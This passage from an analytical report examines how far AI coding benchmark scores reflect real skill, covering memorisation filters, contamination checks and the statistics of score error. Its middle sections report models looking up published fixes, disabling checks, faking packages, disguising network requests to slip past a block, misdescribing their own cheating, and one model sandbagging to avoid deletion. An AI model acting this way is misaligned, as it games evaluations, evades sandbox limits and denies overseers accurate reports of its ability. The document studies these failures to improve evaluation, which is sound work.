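Factors other than memory could explain some or all of the 15 points that Opus 4.6 loses between SWE-bench Verified and the new tasks. The new tasks come from 46 repositories instead of 12, they may be harder, and the harness is different. It is safer to compare the gap between models on each benchmark. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost tied on SWE-bench Verified, and on the new tasks they are three points apart, which is less than two tasks. So there is no sign that one of them relied on memory much more than the other, though both could have relied on it equally.

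Since February, some of SWE-rebench's larger tasks have also given models the names of the functions that the tests call, so a model no longer gains from remembering those names from training.

New tasks are soon older than the latest models. All 57 tasks predate GPT-5.4, which was released in March 2026, although its training data may end well before then. Testing on new tasks also requires access to the model, and the April leaderboard doesn't include Mythos Preview.

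Writing tasks from scratch goes further, because no public fix exists for a model to remember. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had practising engineers write 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects and kept 76 of them private. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap that was not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0%. On DeepSWE, Gemini 3.8 Flash had been within half a point of GPT-6 Astra. Memory is only one possible reason the gap between those two models is wider on ExpertCrowd-SWE, since Pigott selected tasks that current frontier models found difficult. A model may also know these projects well from training, but a programmer who had worked with them would know them well too.

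Repairing an old benchmark doesn't have the same effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), released in October, repaired or retired 480 of the 731 public tasks and made it harder to cheat during the test. Frontier systems now solve almost all the tasks. But the original fixes were public before these models were trained, and the paper says its rules don't prevent memorisation.

### Filtering out suspect solutions

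Another approach is to look at the solutions a model produced, remove tasks where it seems to have remembered the answer, and recalculate the score. The simplest filter measures how much of a solution's text matches the reference solution. *SWE Atlas* (2026) measured this overlap for its own tasks in refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and test writing, and found far less than word-for-word memorisation would produce. This doesn't rule out other kinds of contamination.

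*PatchBench* (2026) gives an example of what such a filter can miss. A developer had fixed a security flaw by adding a boundary check. OpenAI's Codex put the same check in the same place, with the same return value, but worded the error messages differently and added a comment. A plain text comparison would underestimate how similar the two fixes are. But a good programmer might have written the same check without seeing the original.

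Sometimes the task itself contains the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual review which found that the issue or its comments contained the answer for 32.67% of successful solutions. In these cases, a solution may match the reference because the model read the issue carefully rather than because it saw the answer in training. All of these filters are limited because they examine the finished code and not how the model arrived at it.

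Anthropic used a more elaborate filter for the Mythos Preview system card. A Claude model compared every solution with the reference solution and estimated, from 0 to 1, how likely it was that the solution had been memorised. It looked for signs like distinctive comments, or identical code where other approaches would have worked. Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate, rule-based check looked for long stretches of matching comments. Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by every model in the comparison, and treated a task as suspect if any attempt was flagged.

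Anthropic recalculated the scores of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 at every possible threshold for the judge's estimates. At a threshold of 0.7, for example, it kept only the tasks for which no model's estimate was above 0.7. This removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at every threshold on SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual, apart from noise at the strictest thresholds, where fewer than about 30 tasks were left.

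Anthropic says both that memorisation is "not a primary explanation" for the improvement and that it "does not explain" the improvement at all. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own reading of the chart. Adding the suspect tasks back lowers the older models' scores but leaves Mythos Preview's about the same. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks, which the older models couldn't solve on their own.

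### Dupree's objection

All of this depends on how good the judge is. In a blog post that Point Estimate discusses, K. Matthew Dupree argued that an unreliable judge could clear a model whose entire improvement came from memory. Dupree's simulation, which kmdupr33 published in *anthropic-error*, has 500 tasks. The simulated Opus 4.6 solves about 80% of them. The simulated Mythos Preview solves the same tasks plus half of those Opus 4.6 failed, for a total of about 90%. By design, all of the extra solutions come from memory.

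The simulated judge is poor but better than chance. It starts with a random estimate between 0.05 and 0.9 for each task, and raises it by a random amount when Mythos Preview remembered the solution. On average, Mythos Preview still leads by 9.4 points at a threshold of 0.7 and by 9.2 points at 0.5. Someone looking at the resulting chart would conclude that the improvement was real.

But the code filters tasks differently from Anthropic. It removes tasks from each model's score using only that model's estimates, so the two models are scored on different sets of tasks. Anthropic removed a task for all models if any model's estimate looked suspect. With that rule, the lead in the simulation falls to about 4.5 points at a threshold of 0.7 and 2.7 points at 0.5. Dupree's point still holds, since the lead should be zero, but Anthropic's filter would have revealed much more of the problem than the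 simulation's filter does.

A smaller example shows how inaccurate the judge would have to be. Suppose an old model solves 400 of 500 tasks, and a new model solves the same 400 plus 65 more, all from memory. These numbers are close to the scores of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified. Any other tasks the judge removes by mistake are ones both models solved.

| Judge | Remembered tasks removed | Other tasks removed | Old model | New model | Lead |
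|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 80.0% | 93.0% | 13.0 points |
| Perfect | 65 | 0 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 0 points |
| Mediocre | 40 | 20 | 86.4% | 92.0% | 5.7 points |
| Poor | 20 | 40 | 81.8% | 92.0% | 10.2 points |

The poor judge removes 12% of the benchmark, and the lead shrinks by only 2.8 points. Both figures are within the ranges Anthropic reported, even though the new model's whole advantage comes from memory. The new model's score barely changes while the old model's rises, as in Anthropic's chart.

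The same arithmetic applies to the real results. Mythos Preview led by 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, so it still led by at least 9.6 points after filtering at 0.7. With 425 to 460 tasks left, at least 41 of the roughly 65 extra tasks it solved remained. If memory explained the whole lead, the judge would have to have missed more than 60% of the remembered solutions. On SWE-bench Pro, at least 130 of about 178 extra tasks remained, so the judge would have to have missed more than 70%.

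Anthropic's filter is good evidence against large-scale copying but weak evidence against partial memory. Its judge compares code with the reference solution, so it would probably not miss that many cases if the model were reciting whole solutions. It could easily miss them if the model remembered only a name or an unstated requirement, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. This matters most on SWE-bench Verified, where a remembered detail can be enough to pass a faulty task and Mythos Preview passed at least 51 such tasks.

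### Two puzzles in Anthropic's chart

Point Estimate measured the bars in Anthropic's chart and found that the median memorisation estimate was 42% on SWE-bench Pro and 35% on SWE-bench Verified. One would expect the estimate to be lower on SWE-bench Pro, because Scale AI designed it to be harder to memorise and OpenAI's probe found much less contamination in it. Point Estimate concludes that either Anthropic's training data contained more SWE-bench Pro solutions than expected, or the judge's estimates are unreliable.

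The second explanation seems more likely. Taken literally, a median of 42% would mean that at least one of the models had memorised at least a fifth of SWE-bench Pro. The requirements and function names in the benchmark's instructions could also raise the estimates by making independent solutions look more like the reference. Longer solutions leave more room for similarities. The judge may still be able to pick out the most suspicious solutions, but its estimates shouldn't be read as actual probabilities.

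Anthropic's chart and main table also give different SWE-bench Pro scores for Mythos Preview, although according to the caption they should match when no tasks are removed. The table gives 77.8%, but the chart implies 84.8%, as a Reddit user noticed. The difference is about 51 tasks, and Point Estimate found no gap nearly as large on the other benchmarks. The chart may come from a different run or use different grading. In either case, the filtered results for SWE-bench Pro may not apply to the published score, and the estimate above that the judge must have missed more than 70% assumes that the two scores match. Anthropic kept using 77.8%, including in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 two weeks later.

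### Evidence from other tests

Anthropic also points to Mythos Preview's gains on internal coding benchmarks that are not in any training data. This is better evidence than the filter, because it doesn't depend on recognising memorised code. If a model improves as much on private tasks as on public ones, memorisation can't be the main reason for the improvement. But Anthropic's discussion of memorisation doesn't name these benchmarks or give their scores, so readers can't check whether the gains were similar in size to those on public benchmarks.

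One public result supports Anthropic's view. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Mythos Preview's training data ended, and the model scored 97.6% on it, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. That improvement is much larger than on any version of SWE-bench, although it is in mathematics, not programming. However, the memorisation check left out SWE-bench Multimodal, the SWE-bench version on which Mythos Preview improved most.

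More direct tests would be easy to run. Point Estimate suggests giving the model only the task description, without the code, and asking it to explain the solution. Another option is to give it the first sentence of a task and ask for the rest. Anthropic ran a similar test on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of the questions without tools or time to think. Some of those answers came with long, genuine deductions, so Anthropic considers 15.1%, the figure for short answers, a better upper limit on memorisation.

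Anthropic has kept using its filter. According to *SWE Atlas*, the release notes for Opus 4.7 describe screening the same three SWE-bench versions and excluding flagged tasks from the headline scores. Ganhotra (2026) goes further in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, calling for every leaderboard to publish its checks for leaked answers, any audit results, and a second score for the tasks that pass those checks.

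## Checking whether the agent looked the answers up during the test

Using newer tasks makes it less likely that a model has memorised the solutions, but it doesn't stop an agent from looking up a fix that was published before the test was run. SWE-bench tasks are especially vulnerable because they all come from bugs that someone has already fixed in public.

### Where an agent can find the fix

The agent's copy of the project often contains the full change history, including changes made after the task's starting point, so the agent can search it for the original fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes this in a task on bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from web pages. Before editing anything, the agent searched the history for an issue number and found the exact change it needed. The benchmark's normal set-up prevents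 this by giving the agent a history with only one entry, the faulty code.

With web access, an agent can also read the merged pull request on GitHub or download a newer release of the software. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, caught OpenAI's o3 doing this on two of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that some issues link to the merged fix.

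Training can teach a model to look up answers, because it rewards the model for passing tests regardless of method. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model at the AI company Poolside whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have topped the leaderboard, but the model hadn't improved similarly on other benchmarks. It had been searching the project history for answers. After Poolside removed the later entries, agents looked on GitHub, and once GitHub was blocked, they tried web archives and package registries (sites that distribute software packages).

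### Cursor's study

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a 2026 study of answer lookup on SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool and trains its own model, Composer. An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, without seeing which had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Across all 731 runs, Opus 4.8 found the fix on the web in 57% and in the project history in 9%.

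Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness that hid the history and blocked all network access except to package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point.

Lookup mattered less to the score than the 63% suggests. Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks and retrieved the fix for about 401 of them, which is 55% of all tasks in the benchmark. But its score fell by only 14.1 points, or about 103 tasks. If nothing else changed, it could have solved the other 298 without help, or about three quarters of the 401.

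That estimate could be off in either direction. Blocking the web may have interfered with honest work, in which case lookup mattered less than the drop suggests. But the package registries stayed open, and agents can get newer versions of the software there, so some lookup may have continued.

A check during the repair of SWE-bench Pro gave a similar result. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, or 68%. It may have failed some of the other 114 by chance.

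Looking up answers also helps explain why some models score above a benchmark's fair ceiling, which is about 75% to 77% for the original SWE-bench Pro. Opus 4.8 scored well above that ceiling with web access and slightly below it in the stricter harness.

### How lookup distorts comparisons

If newer models look up more answers than older ones, their lead will be exaggerated. Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual show how large this effect can be:

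| Model and effort | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 points |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 points |

Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks from 14.8 points to 6.0, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappears. Composer 2.5 goes from 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 to 4.5 points behind it.

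Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models look up answers far more often, but notes that GPT models don't show the same increase. Other studies make the pattern less clear even for Claude. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), the benchmark company Datacurve found that about 25% of Opus 4.6's SWE-bench Pro passes came from the project history, compared with 18% for Opus 4.7. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues found that removing later changes from the history lowered Opus 4.6's SWE-bench Pro score by 6.87 points (*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, 2026). Opus 5 is newer than any of these models, but with web access it contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

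Differences in prompts may explain much of this. Cursor saw more lookup attempts when it told models to keep working without stopping, and Gupta and colleagues found a larger effect when they prompted models to inspect the history. The amount of lookup in one company's runs is therefore a poor guide to the amount in another's.

Cursor's task images were also out of date. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later changes from their images, but this only prevents agents from finding answers in the repository's history. Opus 4.8 found most of its answers on the web.

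Cursor also has a commercial interest in these results, since its article recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and Cursor says it doesn't consider the model's standard score there reliable. Private code alone doesn't solve the problem, since the software company Superconductor found answers leaking through the history of its own private codebase. After Superconductor fixed the leak, Composer 2.5 fell from 8th place to 16th.

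Cursor's published results don't include Mythos Preview. A lookup effect as large as the one for Opus 4.8 would account for more than half of Mythos Preview's 24-point lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. However, Anthropic's memorisation filter should also flag many fixes that a model looked up, and most of the lead remained after filtering. Large-scale lookup therefore probably doesn't explain the lead.

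### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent can also write code that satisfies the tests without solving the problem. CAISI found that o4-mini did this on five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In one task, a check in the code failed when some keys and values overlapped. The fix suggested in the issue was to remove the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the check.

Some shortcuts don't appear in the submitted code. The original SWE-bench Pro harness ran the tests in the same environment the agent had just used. SWE-Bench Pro V2 showed that a scripted agent could therefore get full marks by replacing Python with a program that printed "PASSED". When the network was closed, the real agents Gemini 3.8 Flash, Opus 5 and Inkling (an open-weight model) faked software packages they couldn't download. Their solutions passed in their own environments but failed when the evaluators applied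 the same code changes to a clean copy.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents try shortcuts on 20 long projects, such as building a C compiler. An AI judge helped review 1,300 trials. In 13.8% of them, the agent took at least one step towards a shortcut, such as probing the grader or reading a solution file. In 10.2%, it submitted work that deliberately bypassed the tests.

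None of those 132 submissions earned credit. But a shortcut that left no trace could have passed both the grader and the audit, so Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. They found a bypass in 26.0% of submissions from GPT-5.5, 22.0% from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% from Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 is also one of the models Datacurve caught copying from project history, so a low rate of one kind of cheating doesn't rule out another.

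How an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a result. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability.

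Counting every lookup as a failure can also make a model look much worse than it is. By Cursor's figures, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% on SWE-bench Pro that way, but it scored 73.0% when it had to work without most of its sources. Rerunning the tasks with the answers out of reach is usually better, though it costs more.

### What to look for in a report

A coding report should say which parts of the internet the agent could reach. Blocking specific sites is weaker protection than allowing only specific ones, because fixes exist in so many places. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), clearly describes how its test hides the code's original history until grading and blocks five GitHub addresses. It also warns that stronger models may find other routes. SWE-Bench Pro V2 allowed the agent to reach only the server running the model.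 Gemini tried to get around this by disguising a download request as traffic to that server, but the request failed.

Removing project history also removes useful information, since programmers often read old changes to understand why code works as it does. Deleting only the changes made after the task's starting point preserves that information. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter policy, which forbids agents to inspect the history and fails otherwise successful runs in which they do. The policy also bans web retrieval, and the paper acknowledges that agents may lose useful context from links in an issue as a result.

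The report should also specify who checked the transcripts (the records of what the agent did) and what they looked for. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes using several AI reviewers, giving them the intended solutions, and having people check what they flag. CAISI also learned from reading transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other evaluators had not.

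Asking the model whether it cheated is no substitute for checking. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat in the institute's hacking tests. When asked about it afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

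Agents can have legitimate reasons to use the web during a test. Some Terminal-Bench tasks require downloads, and programmers routinely install packages and read documentation. Finding an existing fix can also be the right way to repair a real program. But a score meant to show how well a model fixes new bugs shouldn't depend on looking up existing fixes, since a new bug wouldn't have one yet. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline but lets agents in hacking tests install packages and visit selected sites.

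Some cases are borderline. In one Terminal-Bench task, Poolside's agent had to work out how an image was produced and found a small program online that solved a similar problem. Adams and colleagues don't dismiss this as cheating, because adapting solutions to related problems is an important part of programming. The rules should make clear what is allowed. When Poolside told a model not to copy online solutions or search the history for them, cheating decreased but didn't stop.

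### When a model realises it is being tested

Clues in a task can reveal that its bug has already been fixed. In one of Cursor's runs, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The test environment contained a newer version of jq, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

Awareness of a test can also raise a score, even if the agent looks nothing up. For example, GPT-5.2 added `edit_only` partly to account for the hidden tests. A programmer doing the same job for a real user might have left it out.

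A model can also lower its own score. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to protect itself.

Frontier models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Opus 4.6, would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 89% of the time, and the weakest models about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often models consider whether they're being tested while working, or whether doing so changes their scores.

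Anthropic used tools that read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity to look for changes in behaviour caused by awareness of being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, the tools linked this awareness to a specific choice the model made. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company doesn't say how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse. The audit wasn't a coding benchmark, so the 43% can't be used to correct a coding score. Transcripts alone may reveal little about this effect. IAPS reports that in the UK institute's tests, Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions.

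## Working out how much of a difference is chance

A model's benchmark score could have come out a few points higher or lower by chance, even if every task is sound and the model neither remembered nor looked up any answers. The likely size of this variation depends mostly on the score and the number of tasks, so a reader can often work it out without the developer's help.

### Two sources of chance

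A benchmark score depends partly on which tasks the designers happened to pick and how the model happened to approach them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary collection of similar tasks, so the score estimates how the model would do on the whole collection. Readers usually want to know this, since few care whether a model can fix one particular set of 500 bugs.

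*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which chance comes only from the choice of questions. Model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Each model would give the same answers if the test were rerun, but with a different 100 questions, either score would typically change by about five. B's lead of two is therefore weak evidence that B is better.

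If a model makes K attempts at each of n tasks, the two sources add up like this:

variance of the score = (T + A/K) / n

T measures how much the model's chance of success differs from task to task, and A measures how much its results vary on the same task. Extra attempts at each task shrink only A's part of the variance, while extra tasks shrink both parts. In Miller's example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so A is twice T. A second attempt at each task then cuts the variance by a third, six attempts in total cut it by five ninths, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

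### The standard error

With one attempt per task, T and A add up to p(1−p), where p is the score as a fraction. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is therefore

√(p(1−p)/n).

For a score of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 1.5 points on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, and 4.2 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times with new tasks, about 95% of such intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

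The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard errors are 1.1 points for Mythos Preview and 1.8 for Opus 4.6, so the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points. The 13.1-point gap between the models is about six times that. Two equally good models would show a gap this large less than once in a billion comparisons, so chance doesn't explain it. Faulty tests, memorized answers or looked-up answers still could, because the standard error doesn't account for them.

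OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports a Terminal-Bench 2.0 score of 82.7% for GPT-5.5, against 82.0% for Mythos Preview. The gap amounts to less than one task, and the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points, so either model could be several points better than the other.

Mythos Preview's score is somewhat more precise than this calculation assumes, because it averages five attempts at each task. Under a simple model that Wang found to fit many benchmarks, T and A are equal, and five attempts per task reduce the standard error from 4.1 points to about 3.2. Putting the 445 attempts into the formula as if they were 445 tasks would wrongly give a standard error of 1.8 points. Miller warns against this because attempts at the same task are not independent.

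Two models can also be statistically tied on a large benchmark. Point Estimate compares Mythos Preview's 83.1% with GPT-5.5's 81.8% on CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks. The 1.3-point gap is slightly smaller than its standard error. In R&D World's table, Mythos 5 leads the related model Fable 5 by 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro and 0.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, or two or three tasks on each. Its 3.7-point lead on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is also only about three tasks.

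### Comparing two models task by task

The two models attempted the same tasks, but the calculations above treat them as if they had attempted different ones. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. If an unlucky choice of tasks lowers both scores, it affects the difference between them much less.

With one attempt per task, the tasks that both models pass or both fail say nothing about which is better. Only the tasks on which they disagree matter. If model A alone passes a tasks and model B alone passes b, the gap in standard errors is approximately

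(a − b) / √(a + b).

Suppose model A passes 410 of 500 tasks (82%) and model B passes 400 (80%). These scores don't show how many tasks only one model passed, which affects how easily chance could have produced the gap. If A passed 12 tasks that B failed, and B passed 2 that A failed, the gap is 2.7 standard errors, which is decent evidence that A is better. If those counts are 50 and 40, the gap is only 1.1 standard errors, and chance could easily have produced it.

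Anthropic hasn't published the task-by-task results for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but the formula still gives a range for the gap in standard errors. Mythos Preview passed about 65 more tasks than Opus 4.6 and failed about 30. The gap is 5.8 standard errors if Opus 4.6 passed all of the tasks that Mythos Preview failed, and 8.1 if it passed none of them.

Wang compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that when two models have similar scores, the standard error of their difference, calculated task by task, is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. This holds closely on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how large the gap between two models must be for a 95% interval to exclude a tie when both score near 80% with one attempt per task.

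| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap needed using only the two scores | Gap typically needed task by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| SWE-bench Pro (public) | 731 | 4.1 points | 2.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 11.8 points | 8.3 points |

Averaging over several attempts helps most when the two models are very similar. Such models fail mostly the same tasks, so most of the noise in the difference between their scores comes from variation between attempts. Wang shows this with two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between them was 1.7 standard errors with one result per task, and 3.5 when Wang averaged the results of five successive checkpoints.

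### Tasks from the same project

These formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Nearly half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, and a model that knows Django well will tend to do well on all of them, so the benchmark provides less information than 500 unrelated tasks would.

Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which add a term for how strongly results within a group are correlated. The term is zero when the results are uncorrelated and grows with the correlation, until a group whose results always match counts as a single task. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one. On another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

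Even a weak correlation between task results matters when many tasks come from the same project. Suppose 240 of the 500 tasks come from one project, such as Django, and the correlation between any two of their results is just 0.02. At a score of 80%, the standard error rises from 1.8 points to about 3.2. The effect on a comparison between two models may be smaller, because any familiarity with Django that they share cancels out. But if only one of them knows the project unusually well, its lead may not carry over to other software. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 would still be more than three standard errors even if clustering nearly doubled the standard error.

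Published standard errors may be too small for other reasons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines to be 40% to 60% too small. Some of the error they leave out comes from the wording of prompts and from AI judges. Coding benchmarks graded by automated tests have no error from AI judges, but prompt wording can still affect their scores.

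### How much scores change from run to run

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary because of chance in the attempts alone. They ran three open-weight models on all of SWE-bench Verified, in two harnesses and at two temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 it should always pick the most likely one. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

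In each combination, nothing changed between the ten runs, yet the best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance of a single run from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. If a model scores two or three points higher than its predecessor in a single run, the difference may be due to chance alone.

Setting the temperature to 0 never gave a lower standard deviation than the usual temperature, and in half of the combinations the standard deviation was above 1.5 points. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they process at the same time, and this can be enough to change a token. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this variation. Doing so changes the model's behaviour, and it can turn tasks the model sometimes solves into tasks it always or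 never solves, which increases the error from the choice of tasks.

A tiny difference can grow because everything a model writes influences what it writes next. In one task, the model had to add a method to Django's `Paginator` class. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then the model wrote in one run that it would search for the class, and in the other that it would check the Django source code. The first run searched a single file and put the method in the wrong place, which broke the code. The second searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and passed.

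The three models averaged between 16% and 64%, well below current frontier models' scores. Scores close to 100% should vary less, because few tasks have uncertain outcomes. For a model at 93.9%, Wang's formula implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 points between runs. Variation is still large on tests that the best models often fail. For example, Mythos Preview had a five-point spread on SWE-bench Multimodal.

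Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a comparison needs. The number is

2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the models. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With their median σ of 1.5 points, each model needs nine runs to reveal a difference of two points, and 36 runs to reveal one point. Two runs each are enough for five points.

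Those runs show only that one model is better on these 500 tasks. Whether we can conclude that it would also be better on similar new tasks depends on how many tasks were tested. In an example where chance doesn't affect the attempts, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference would take about 970 independent tasks. SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro's public set and Terminal-Bench each have fewer.

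### One set of attempts, several scores

Repeated attempts also let a developer choose how to summarise them. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the standard estimate of pass@k is

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them include only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 92%.

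*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that calculating the chance of at least one success in five tries directly from a measured success rate gives a result that is too low on average. For the 30% success rate, that calculation is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

The opposite measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. With 3 successes in 10, pass^5 is zero. These are the results for one of the models in the randomness study, DeepSWE-preview, in one harness:

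| How the attempts are summarised | Score |
|---|---|
| All five of five attempts succeed (pass^5) | 15.5% |
| Average of ten runs (pass@1) | 34.4% |
| Best of ten runs | 37.0% |
| At least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) | 52.9% |

If a company published the 52.9% next to a rival's pass@1 of 45%, the weaker model would appear to be ahead.

A model can get similar scores on repeated runs while solving quite different tasks. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early harness, reports six runs of GPT-4 on the 300-task version of SWE-bench. Each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks, but the six runs together solved 32.7%.

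Best results can also make an unreliable model look reliable. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, an Opus model and a Qwen model both reached 0.80 in their best run on one task, but Qwen's other runs were much more erratic. On another task, one model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the software started in the same state every time.

Pass@k is a fair measure if the user can tell which attempt worked. Otherwise it gives the model too much credit, because it uses the hidden tests to find a working attempt. An early OpenAI coding model solved 37.7% of a set of short problems in one attempt. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved 77.5% when the hidden tests were used to pick the best attempt, and 44.5% when the researchers picked the one to which the model gave the highest average probability. A programmer without a ready-made set of tests is closer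 to the second case.

### Very small samples

When the AI Security Institute gave models ten attempts at a simulated network, Mythos Preview completed it three times and GPT-5.5 twice. The ordinary formula is unreliable with so few attempts. For 2 successes in 10, it gives an interval from −5% to 45%, even though a success rate can't be negative. For 0 in 10, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to succeed.

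The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by using exact probabilities instead of an approximation. These are the 95% intervals:

| Successes in 10 attempts | Ordinary formula | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% |
| 2 | −5% to 45% | 3% to 56% |
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% |

The intervals for 3 and 2 successes overlap almost completely, and five successes can't be split more evenly between two models. Point Estimate describes the comparison as having "very wide uncertainty". If one model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, another would have to succeed in at least 9 of 10 for Fisher's exact test, a standard way of comparing such counts, to find a significant difference at the 5% level.

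Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. With 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which is 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 questions, or a simple Bayesian interval, which is almost the same. Their advice also applies to parts of larger benchmarks, such as the questions in one programming language or at one difficulty level.

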